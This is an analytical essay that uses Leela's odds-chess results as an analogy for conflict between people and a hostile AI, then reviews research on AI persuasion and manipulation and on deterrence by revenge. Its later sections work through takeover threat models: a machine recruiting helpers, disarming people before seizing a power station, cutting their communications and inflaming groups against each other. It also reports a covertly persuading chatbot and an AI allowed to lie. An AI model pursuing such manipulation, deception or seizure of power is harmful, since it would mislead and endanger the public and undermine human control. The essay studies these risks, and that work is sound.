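Suppose that L is 10 and Leela is evaluating a trap. Six of the first ten visits go to the correct reply, which leaves Leela lost, and four go to a natural mistake that lets Leela win. Search-contempt freezes this split, which keeps the trap's value at about 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. An ordinary search would send almost every later visit to the correct reply, and the trap's value would fall towards zero. If a quieter move is worth 0.1 whatever the opponent does, an ordinary search eventually chooses the quiet move, while search-contempt chooses the trap. Leela still searches deeper for its own best moves after either reply.

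Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Ordinary search did better at 800 nodes than at 100, but lost most of that gain by 20,000 nodes because the opponent in its calculations had become too strong. Search-contempt kept improving. A test against one fixed opponent might exaggerate the benefit, but Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online, enough to turn an even match into an expected score of about 70%.

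Leela can play worse if it misjudges the opponent's strength in either direction. If the search stops improving the opponent's replies too early, Leela plays moves that only a very weak player would fail to punish. Mcgowan says that a newer version guards against this by using the ordinary method for part of each search. Leela can also overestimate the opponent. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, it is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% despite the odds, so when the opening goes badly, it often allows a draw by repetition against weaker players it would probably have beaten.

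### Results against strong players

Leela has beaten some of the world's best players in blitz, in which each player typically has about three minutes for the game plus two seconds a move. Kaufman reported in a forum discussion, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5–0.5 at knight odds. Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second by May 2025, lost 14–2, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). Nakamura later lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds despite moving first in eight of the fourteen games, Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Between February and early December 2025, Leela won 39 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, drew 11 and lost 9.

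People do much better when they have time to think. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played eight games at knight odds against the chess engine Leela. He had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela took only a second or two over each move. Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five.

The largest slow event took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela's opponents had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings ranged from 1900 to 2463 and averaged 2166, though many were young and probably stronger than their ratings suggested. Leela still moved at blitz speed, playing up to twelve games at once on a home computer. Its results corresponded to a rating of 2321, about 600 points lower than in its blitz games against top grandmasters.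 According to Leela Chess Zero, a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds in slow games, so most grandmasters should still win.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test for the human players. Leela gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 further games. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day.

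Results from casual games probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who win consistently stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing carry on. Many players also copy Leela's fast pace, although they have time to think.

### How people beat it

Successful players keep the game simple. Before his match, Navara studied more than 250 games move by move, then followed five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep positions quiet, avoid creating weaknesses and watch the clock. In the five human wins in Jerusalem, the players also exchanged pieces to reach endings they could win. None of them scored below 97% for accuracy, a measure based on Stockfish's judgement of their moves, while some players who lost scored 90–92%.

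Simple positions help the human player because even a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long game. In the queen-for-knight games, defeating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. If a player has a 1% chance of making a decisive mistake on each move, the chance of getting through 70 moves without one is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. At 2% per move, it falls to 24%. Complicated positions and time pressure raise the chance of a mistake on each move, while exchanging pieces lowers it and can also shorten the game. Leela doesn't need to predict a particular mistake if it keeps creating positions where mistakes are likely.

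The chess engine Leela needs enough pieces to exploit human mistakes. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Leela then had too few pieces to threaten much, and the reader could check each of Leela's possible moves for danger.

In odds chess, at least, the best defence against a machine that relies on human error is patient, conventional play. Nobody in these accounts won by playing wildly or unpredictably. Erratic moves would have given back the extra material, and anger or haste would have made further mistakes more likely.

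### Chess as an analogy for conflict with AI

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared people fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. The amateur can expect to lose without knowing how. *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, written partly in reply, argues that even an amateur can beat the chess engine Stockfish if the amateur has an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have an advantage in resources large enough to outweigh its intelligence.

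Leela has since done far better without its queen than the essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicted for another chess program, AlphaZero. The essay estimated AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. Losing its queen should therefore reduce AlphaZero to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. Kaufman reported in January 2025 that Leela had won 338 one-minute games at queen odds against very highly rated online players, drawn 50 and lost 58. By December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero, a person needed to be close to international master strength, one level below grandmaster, to break even at queen odds in blitz.

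Both essays judged the value of a queen using engines that were not designed to play without one. A later reviewer of the first essay concluded that Leela severely undermined its main result. The essay's more modest claim, that some disadvantages are too great for any intelligence to overcome, is still reasonable, and the near-beginner's win with four extra pieces supports it. But it is easy to overestimate such a disadvantage when the only evidence comes from a machine that isn't designed to exploit people's mistakes.

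Chess also differs from a real conflict in ways that help the machine. The rules are fixed, both sides can see the whole board, and similar positions recur. Leela's developers could play hundreds of thousands of training games, compare versions, and use results against people to choose its openings. By December 2025 its odds versions had played more than a million games on the chess site Lichess. A machine would have no such practice before its first conflict with humanity. If it was wrong about how people would respond, it might discover this only after its attack had begun. People would lack practice too, and practice also helps them. Xiong said the many one-minute games he had already played at queen odds were useful in the queen-for-knight challenge.

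Other differences favour the more intelligent side. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* mentions secret information, new technology, betrayal and a far wider choice of strategies. A hostile AI could also wait until its position improved, whereas a chess player who is a rook down has to start playing. But an AI that still depended on people for electricity and computers might start with a disadvantage much greater than a missing queen.

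Barak and Edelman object in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people in a real conflict would have AI tools of their own. This is a serious weakness in the analogy, because the Jerusalem event and the 2026 challenge both excluded computer help. A player who could consult Stockfish would have little trouble winning with an extra rook. The objection depends on people having tools they can trust and enough time to use them.

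Barak and Edelman also argue that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term planning, because the world is chaotic. They argue the same about manipulation, since being much cleverer than a dog is little help in persuading it to give up a bone. But Leela doesn't need a long plan to succeed. It keeps the position difficult, waits for a serious error to bring the scores closer, and then exploits smaller ones. Chaos is a weaker defence against this approach, because the machine doesn't need to know when or where the errors will occur.

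The lack of practice may also matter less than it seems, because human behaviour is so heavily documented. Leela practised largely against programs that had learned from records of human games, and what it learned worked against real grandmasters. A hostile machine might likewise build imitations of people from their messages, purchases and public decisions, and practise against those. It could also study individuals. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could predict a player's mistakes from their past games, though it does not yet do so.

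Chess records are unusually good, though. They come from the same game that Leela plays, there are millions of them, and each has a clear result. Records of wars and emergencies are fewer and more varied, and none involves people defending themselves against a hostile AI. Records of past behaviour would therefore help a machine most with plans that rely on familiar behaviour, such as persuading an employee to open a convincing email. They would help much less in predicting how governments and armies would respond to an unprecedented attack.

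## Whether emotional people are easy or hard to steer

A machine that depends on people to carry out its plans can be harmed by their mistakes, whereas a chess engine gains from almost any mistake its opponent makes. An AI system without a body might need someone to rent a building or cut a power line, and to keep quiet about it afterwards. Emotion and bias could make such people easier to recruit but also unreliable.

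### Friction

Adam Elkus's essay in The New Atlantis makes a strong case that people would frustrate a scheming machine. He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction, which covers the false reports, broken equipment and human failures that disrupt plans in war. Elkus argues that other people are the greatest source of friction, including those on one's own side. Stories of AI catastrophe tend to leave this out. In one he describes, an AI escapes from the company that built it, turns governments against each other and takes control of their resources, without ever having serious trouble getting people to do what it needs.

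Elkus's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Vladimir Putin planned it largely alone and relied on agents in Ukraine to find out who would collaborate and who would fight. According to Elkus, informants, spies and senior officers told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so Putin badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond. A machine that relied on human informants could have the same problem.

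Elkus also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when American public health bodies had extensive expertise and still failed to get the public to wear masks. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trigger price surges in the software that managed them. A machine that tried to learn about people from online data would encounter many fake users and clicks.

Only the refusal to wear masks is an example of irrationality, and even there people had other reasons, such as distrust of the authorities. The officers who flattered Putin were presumably protecting their careers, and the drivers were earning more money. Much of the friction Elkus describes comes from people having their own goals, and would remain if everyone were perfectly rational.

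Elkus accepts that his objections do not "decisively refute" the catastrophe scenarios. He complains that in them human unreason only ever helps the machine. The plans in his own examples were also unusually demanding. Health officials needed most of the population to change its daily behaviour for months, and Putin needed to take over a country. Some plots would require much less cooperation.

Another possible limit is that people may not be open to much more manipulation than advertisers and politicians already practise, because they learn to resist each new technique. Grace (2022) raises this only as a possibility in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, and guesses that machines generally have a lot of room to outperform people.

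### Steering people with rewards

On the opposing view, biases make people easier to steer, because a machine that can predict how people respond to a situation can create the situation that produces the response it is optimising for. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that find such exploitable biases automatically.

The researchers first trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game, until it could predict a player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this imitation player, which it could play as often as necessary. Practising on real people would have been far too slow. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

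In the first game, players chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever their choice produced a smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its task was to make players prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time.

The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It typically rewarded the target early, so that players settled on it, and then assigned the other square's rewards to moments when players were unlikely to choose it. Some players tried the other square, found nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary then placed a reward on the square they had just left, where they would not see it.

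These players weren't being emotional, and they probably weren't being irrational either. Choosing the square that has paid more often is sensible for someone who doesn't know that an adversary is arranging the payments. The adversary exploited this reasonable way of learning by controlling the payments people learned from.

The adversary did something similar in a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and decided how much to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much of the tripled sum to return. The version trained to maximise its own earnings made generous repayments at first, cut them sharply once it had gained the player's trust, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a program that made random repayments. Another version learned to make the two sides' earnings more equal, so the same method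 can also help people.

In the third task, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about the individual player. It still raised the average number of errors in 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7.

The adversary needed a good model of people. When an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm was tried on the imitation of human players in the first game, they made the target choice only 58% of the time. The adversary also had very favourable conditions, with small stakes, many repetitions and complete control over the rewards. An app that decides what its users see comes closer to these conditions than a conspiracy does. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, points out that billions of people use systems that control rewards, and proposes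 a way to detect when such a system is covertly steering them.

### Persuasion in conversation

Talking someone into something is different from arranging their rewards. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. Researchers have tested AI persuasion much more extensively.

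*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against that of a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

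| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Many later returned for two sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, these debaters shifted opinion by 9.7 points, still about 4 points less than the AI did.

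The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at a similar speed and length. It normally replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

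This is not what one would expect if persuasion worked mainly through emotional weakness. The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes a similar pattern in conversations about conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 12 points when an AI supplied facts without trying to persuade, but by less than 4 when it had to argue without facts. Simon reports that in an earlier British study of more than 42,000 people, tailoring the arguments to people's attitudes and backgrounds made little difference.

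Getting people to act may work differently. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, but people also rated it higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions. They rated it higher on every other quality too, so the ratings don't show which one mattered. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour, though Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations dense with information were less effective in that study.

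Being open to evidence can make a person easier to steer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, though a later correction reversed the increase. A person who changes their mind in response to good evidence is behaving rationally, but a machine can invent the evidence, and few people will check dozens of claims in the middle of a conversation. Someone too stubborn to listen would be safer from the lies but would also miss the truth.

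Most effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### From one conversation to a population

To influence a population, a machine first has to get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to read.

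Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more natural situation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

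The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, which may explain much of the difference. A system could be designed to raise it more often, but users would be more likely to notice. The result still matters because many people already use chatbots every day, and a trusted assistant could plausibly have influenced them gradually without their noticing. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

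Election campaigns have found attention hard to get. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in the 2026 American midterms that sent voters text messages from chatbots. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Suppose that a campaign contacts a million people, 1.7% reply, and the conversation moves opinion among them by 21 points, as in the open conversations above. The net change is

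1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.21 ≈ 3,600 people

or about 0.36% of those contacted. That could decide a very close election, but it is far from control over a population. The real figure would probably be lower, since many of those who reply soon stop.

Tadepalli finds little sign of AI persuasion in the election results either. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats did better than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect an election and most of the money went on advertisements rather than conversations. Conversations with chatbots give stronger evidence that people resist even after they start listening. In a 2024 study reported in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Donald Trump after talking to a chatbot that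 argued for him. That is a clear effect from a six-minute conversation, but it would not change how most committed voters vote.

On the other hand, AI persuasion can be modest and still work better than the alternatives. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, an AI campaign would spend $48–75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, a hostile machine would have an advantage over human campaigners but would still need a great deal of money to move millions of people.

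### When a few helpers are enough

A machine that needs only a few helpers has a much easier task, because it can ignore everyone who refuses. If each person it contacts has a probability p of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N people agrees is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If only one person in a thousand would agree to help, a machine that contacts 5,000 people has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one who will. Ordinary criminals already work this way. Elkus quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that hackers and scammers have stolen huge sums and used bribery and blackmail entirely over the internet. Helpers don't have to be irrational, either. Someone who accepts good money to make an innocent-looking delivery may be making a reasonable choice given what they know.

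The same formula gives the chance that somebody raises the alarm. If one person in a thousand would report the approach to the authorities, a machine that contacts 5,000 people also has a 99.3% chance of being reported at least once. The effect of a report depends on whether anyone acts on it. Email fraud continues even though it is well known, but a credible report that an AI was recruiting saboteurs might lead its owners to shut it down. The machine could reduce the risk by disguising its requests, or by approaching only people it had reason to think would agree.

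Friction becomes much more serious when a plan depends on several people. If a plan requires ten people and each has an 80% chance of doing their part, the chance that all ten do so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A machine could arrange substitutes, but each extra person might inform on it. Elkus's argument is therefore strong for plots that require a long chain of cooperation, such as directing a government through its officials, but much weaker for a plot that needs one technician to connect a cable.

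The formula also shows that variety among people can help a machine as well as hinder it. If everyone responded identically, a machine could persuade either everyone or no one. When people vary, no single message works on everyone, but any given message will probably work on someone. Variety is therefore a better defence against a machine that needs to control a whole population than against one that needs to find a single person willing to reveal a secret.

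### Stubbornness and distrust

Arguing back seems to help people resist persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade something they thought had no real opinions. People who defend their views out of pride, or because they enjoy a quarrel, may therefore be harder to persuade.

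These results also mean recognising a machine is not enough to protect people from it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. Preparation seems to work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief intervention gave people some protection. Knowledge of the subject may help a little too. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was about 7 points among people who knew less about the issue and about 5 among those who knew more.

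Distrust of this sort can be rational. A person who can't check a machine's claims and doesn't know its goals has good reason to give those claims little weight. Grace similarly argues that employers may prefer people to equally capable AI systems because they can't be sure how the systems will behave. Such caution would limit a machine's access to money and positions of responsibility, as well as its influence in conversation.

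Indiscriminate distrust is less useful. People who ignored advice about masks might also ignore a warning that an AI was recruiting helpers. Someone who always does the opposite of what an AI recommends is as easy to steer as someone who always obeys, once the AI has detected the habit.

Emotion can make people easier or harder to steer. The experiments show little about which is more common, because they compared persuaders and arguments rather than angry people with calm ones. Anger may stop someone from listening to a machine's arguments. But a machine that needed two groups to fight wouldn't have to win either group's trust. It might only have to show each group something infuriating about the other, and people who are quick to anger would then be the easiest to use.

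## Anger and spite as credible threats

A quick temper can make people easy to provoke, but it can also deter attacks on them. Suppose a machine could gain 10 units by seizing a power station. The people who lose it could take revenge by wrecking some of the machine's equipment. The machine would then lose 15 units, leaving it worse off than if it had done nothing. But the people would also lose 3 units by taking revenge, and they would not get the power station back. If they care only about what they can still gain or lose, they have no reason to retaliate once the machine has acted. The machine can predict this, so it ignores their threats and takes the power station.

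In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) treats this as the central problem of threats. He defines a threat as a declaration that the speaker will do something they would prefer not to do when the time comes, and suggests the word "warning" for cases where they would want to go ahead anyway. Telling a trespasser you will call the police is a warning, while telling him you will shoot is usually a threat.

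Anger turns a threat that people would rather not carry out into a warning of what they will want to do. If revenge is worth more than 3 to the people who lost the power station, they will want to retaliate. Retaliating isn't irrational in the sense used here, since it serves a goal they have. People who lash out without considering the cost may be acting irrationally, but they are just as dangerous to the machine.

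The machine doesn't need to know which kind of person it faces. It needs only the chance of revenge, q. Seizing the power station is then worth

10 − 15q

on average, which is negative when q is above 2/3. In general, if the gain is G and the damage from revenge is D, a chance of revenge above G/D is enough to deter the machine. A calculating opponent is a good target for this kind of pressure. Schelling observes that threats often fail to control madmen and small children, but a machine that compares expected payoffs will respond to any threat it believes.

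A calm person might also take revenge to build a reputation. In a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978, a chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one after another. The store earns 5 in a town if the competitor stays out, 2 if the competitor enters and the store tolerates it, and nothing if the store starts a price war. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it tolerates the competitor. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter the last competitor, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The store therefore tolerates all 20 competitors and earns 40. If a reputation for price wars had kept out the first 17 and the store had tolerated the last three, it would have earned 91.

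The reasoning fails if competitors think the owner might be spiteful. Even a slight suspicion gives a calm owner a reason to fight early on, because fighting strengthens the suspicion. A few hot-tempered people can therefore make everyone else's threats more believable. This works only while more encounters are to come. A machine that expects to win permanently is in the position of the last competitor, so only a real desire for revenge would deter it.

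### From strategy to emotion

Schelling discusses anger as one of many ways to commit oneself to a course of action. A driver can speed up until stopping is impossible, so the other car has to give way. A government can let whoever is most determined to retaliate make that decision. People can also pretend to want revenge whatever the harm to themselves, though Schelling thinks this option is mainly open to those who really do. He had heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes seem to cultivate a careless attitude to injury, which makes them harder to discipline and better at getting their way.

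One of his examples involves no anger. The Bhats and Charans, hereditary bards in western India, carried large sums of money through country where even a strong escort might not have kept it safe. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to gash his own limbs and finally to stab himself in the heart. Robbers usually gave way because they feared the disgrace of causing his death. The bards were protecting the standing of their caste, which depended on their never backing down. Their method would be useless against a machine that didn't care about disgrace, because a threat has to damage something the machine values.

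In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in March 1959, the nuclear strategist Ellsberg (1968) considers how someone making demands can make a threat credible. If the victim refuses to comply, the blackmailer can accept the refusal or punish it. Punishment would hurt the blackmailer too, so he has to make it plausible that he would carry it out. Ellsberg lists four ways to do this: making a binding commitment, staking something he would lose by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. He adds that Hitler actually was irrational.

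Ellsberg developed the last idea in a second lecture that month, "The Political Uses of Madness". According to McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, Ellsberg described two kinds of useful madness. One is being unpredictable enough that the victim thinks "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything." The other is consistently pursuing abnormal goals, for instance by being indifferent to the cost of a war.

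A 1% chance deters only if the damage is more than 100 times the prize. In the power station example, the damage to the machine from revenge would have to be over 1,000 instead of 15. This sort of unpredictability could therefore be a powerful deterrent for people with nuclear weapons, but it would do little for people with sledgehammers. Machines could use it too, and one with strange goals and little concern for damage could be a very convincing mad blackmailer. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

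Two later economists treated emotions as dispositions that people have whether or not they find them convenient. Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, distinguishes affections, which are lasting goodwill or hatred towards particular others, from passions, which are reactions to what others do. He argues that either can induce a selfish party to cooperate, within limits.

For deterrence, the difference matters a great deal. Suppose that people attack the machine with probability r even if it leaves the power station alone. Leaving it alone now costs the machine 15r on average, so revenge deters it only if

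15q − 15r > 10

The chance of attack therefore has to rise by more than 2/3 when the machine seizes the station. People who hate the machine so much that they would certainly attack it either way give it no reason to hold back. Schelling similarly argues that a threat of nuclear destruction works only with an implied promise to spare an enemy who complies. People who are angry about a particular act can make such a promise, unlike people with a settled hatred of the machine.

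Hirshleifer also says that such emotions can survive in competition with cool self-interest only if they bring material gains as well as the satisfaction of acting on them. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* that they often do. According to the summary in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), anger makes people punish a cheat even when calculation would favour letting the matter go, and guilt stops them from cheating even when calculation would favour it. Frank's theory therefore covers promises as well as threats.

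Frank argued that a vengeful disposition can benefit people even though some acts of revenge harm them. According to Prospect, his book opens with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfield and McCoy families, in which one act of revenge provoked another. But a person whom everyone knows to be vengeful may suffer badly in the occasional feud and still gain from all the times others leave them alone. McManus cites a mathematical model by Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff with a similar result, in which evolution can favour people who reject low offers even when fighting is worse for them.

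These evolutionary arguments apply to contests among people, who had roughly equal power and long experience of one another's tempers. They don't show that anger would be an advantage against an optimising machine, which may have options that a rival family did not.

### When the machine can disarm people first

One such option is to remove the means of revenge before doing anything to provoke it. Suppose the machine can disable the people's weapons at a cost of 4. It can then seize the power station and keep a sure 10 − 4 = 6. Its choices now look like this:

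| Chance of revenge | Seize at once | Disarm, then seize | Leave the station alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 | 6 | 0 | Seize at once |
| 20% | 7 | 6 | 0 | Seize at once |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 0 | Disarm, then seize |
| 80% | −2 | 6 | 0 | Disarm, then seize |

Disarming becomes the better plan when 6 is more than 10 − 15q, that is, when q is above 4/15, or about 27%. The machine never leaves the station alone, however angry people are, so their anger affects only whether it disarms them first. People with a 10% chance of taking revenge lose only the power station, but at 80% they lose their weapons too.

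Deterrence returns only if disarming costs the machine more than 10, because it would then be worse off for doing so. The chance of revenge must also still be above 2/3.

Threatening more damaging revenge makes the problem worse. If the damage doubles to 30, a 34% chance of revenge is enough to stop a machine that cannot disarm people. But a machine that can disarm them, and loses 4 by doing so, will now disarm them whenever the chance is above 13%. Schelling noticed this in the nuclear strategy of the 1950s. A threat of all-out retaliation gives an enemy who decides to act anyway a strong reason to begin with an all-out strike. If one side could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, the other side may also strike first to avoid losing them. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether two rational players could reason their way into war like this,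 as each side's fear adds to the other's.

A machine may not be able to disarm people reliably. If disarming fails with probability f, and revenge is certain whenever it fails, the plan is worth 6 − 15f, which is negative when f is above 40%. People can therefore protect themselves by making their means of revenge hard to find and destroy, for example by keeping them in many places. That takes planning and patience, which a society driven only by anger might not have.

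The threat of revenge also fails if the machine underestimates how likely people are to carry it out. Suppose the true chance of revenge is 90%, but the machine estimates it at 50% and has no way to disarm anyone. It expects to gain 2.5 from seizing the station, so it goes ahead and loses 3.5 on average. The people lose the station, and their revenge usually harms them too. Anger therefore protects people only if the machine can predict their revenge, would be harmed by it, and can't easily prevent it.

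People can also be stopped from fighting back without losing their weapons, if they are kept from acting together. Schelling imagines twenty men held up by a single robber with six bullets. They can overpower him if they are willing to lose six men. But if he announces that he will shoot whoever moves first, each man has a reason to wait for someone else. If he shoots any two who talk to each other, they can't agree on a plan. A temper could help here, because a man too angry to care about the risk would move first, and the other nineteen would no longer have to. A machine that controlled communications would be in the robber's position, except that it might identify the angriest people beforehand.

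### Anger in the laboratory

The ultimatum game tests whether people will give up money for revenge. Many people refuse 30% or less of the money, although refusing leaves both players with nothing. Suppose that people always accept 40% but refuse 20% half the time. Offering 40% leaves the proposer with 60% of the money, while offering 20% leaves an average of 40%. In that case, even a proposer who cares nothing for fairness should make the larger offer.

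*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment on whether a show of anger makes such refusals more believable. Before the proposer divided a dollar, the other player, an actress, sent a written demand for either 50% or 70% and a short video of her face, which was either angry or neutral. The angry face raised the average offer when she demanded 70% but made no difference when she demanded 50%. Proposers presumably already believed that she would refuse less than half. It is harder to believe that she would refuse 50% to hold out for 70%, and the anger made this more plausible. The result fits the theory that anger supports threats, although a dollar is a small stake.

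Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, measured threats and revenge in much more detail. Their 294 participants played 20 rounds and were paired afresh for each one. The first player could share or grab. Sharing ended the round and, in one version, gave the first player $7 and the second $13. Grabbing changed the amounts to $17 and $3, unless the second player punished, which left both with nothing. The researchers varied the amounts so that punishing cost the second player between $1 and $5.

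The table covers the basic game without messages. The last column gives the calculated rate at which the second player must punish grabbing for a first player who cares only about money to do better by sharing. Grabbing always earns the first player $10 more than sharing if the second player accepts it, so the required rate is 10 divided by the amount the grabber stands to lose if punished.

| Cost of punishing | Grabber's loss | Share of grabs punished | Rate needed to deter |
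|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $19 | 65% | 53% |
| $2 | $18 | 48% | 56% |
| $3 | $17 | 38% | 59% |
| $4 | $16 | 23% | 63% |
| $5 | $15 | 8% | 67% |

People paid for revenge, but much less often when it was expensive. A calculating first player who knew these rates would have shared only when revenge cost the second player $1. The human first players behaved somewhat like this, sharing in 68% of rounds when revenge cost $1 but in only 8% when it cost $5.

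The $3 version is close to the power station example, where people lose 3 by taking revenge and the machine loses 15. At a revenge rate of 38%, seizing the station at once would be worth 10 − 15 × 0.38 = 4.3 to the machine. This is well above zero, so the threat of revenge would not deter it, but below the 6 it could get by disarming people first. Anger at about the level seen in the laboratory would therefore make people a target without protecting them. People would probably be far angrier about an attack on their families than about losing $10, so the revenge rate in a war could be much higher, but they could also lose much more by fighting back.

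### How threats create anger

In half the sessions, the second player could send the first player a message, and 54% of the messages contained a threat to punish. First players shared in 58% of all rounds when messages were possible, compared with 41% when they were not, although on the usual theory messages should have no effect because they don't change anyone's payments. In the basic game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message.

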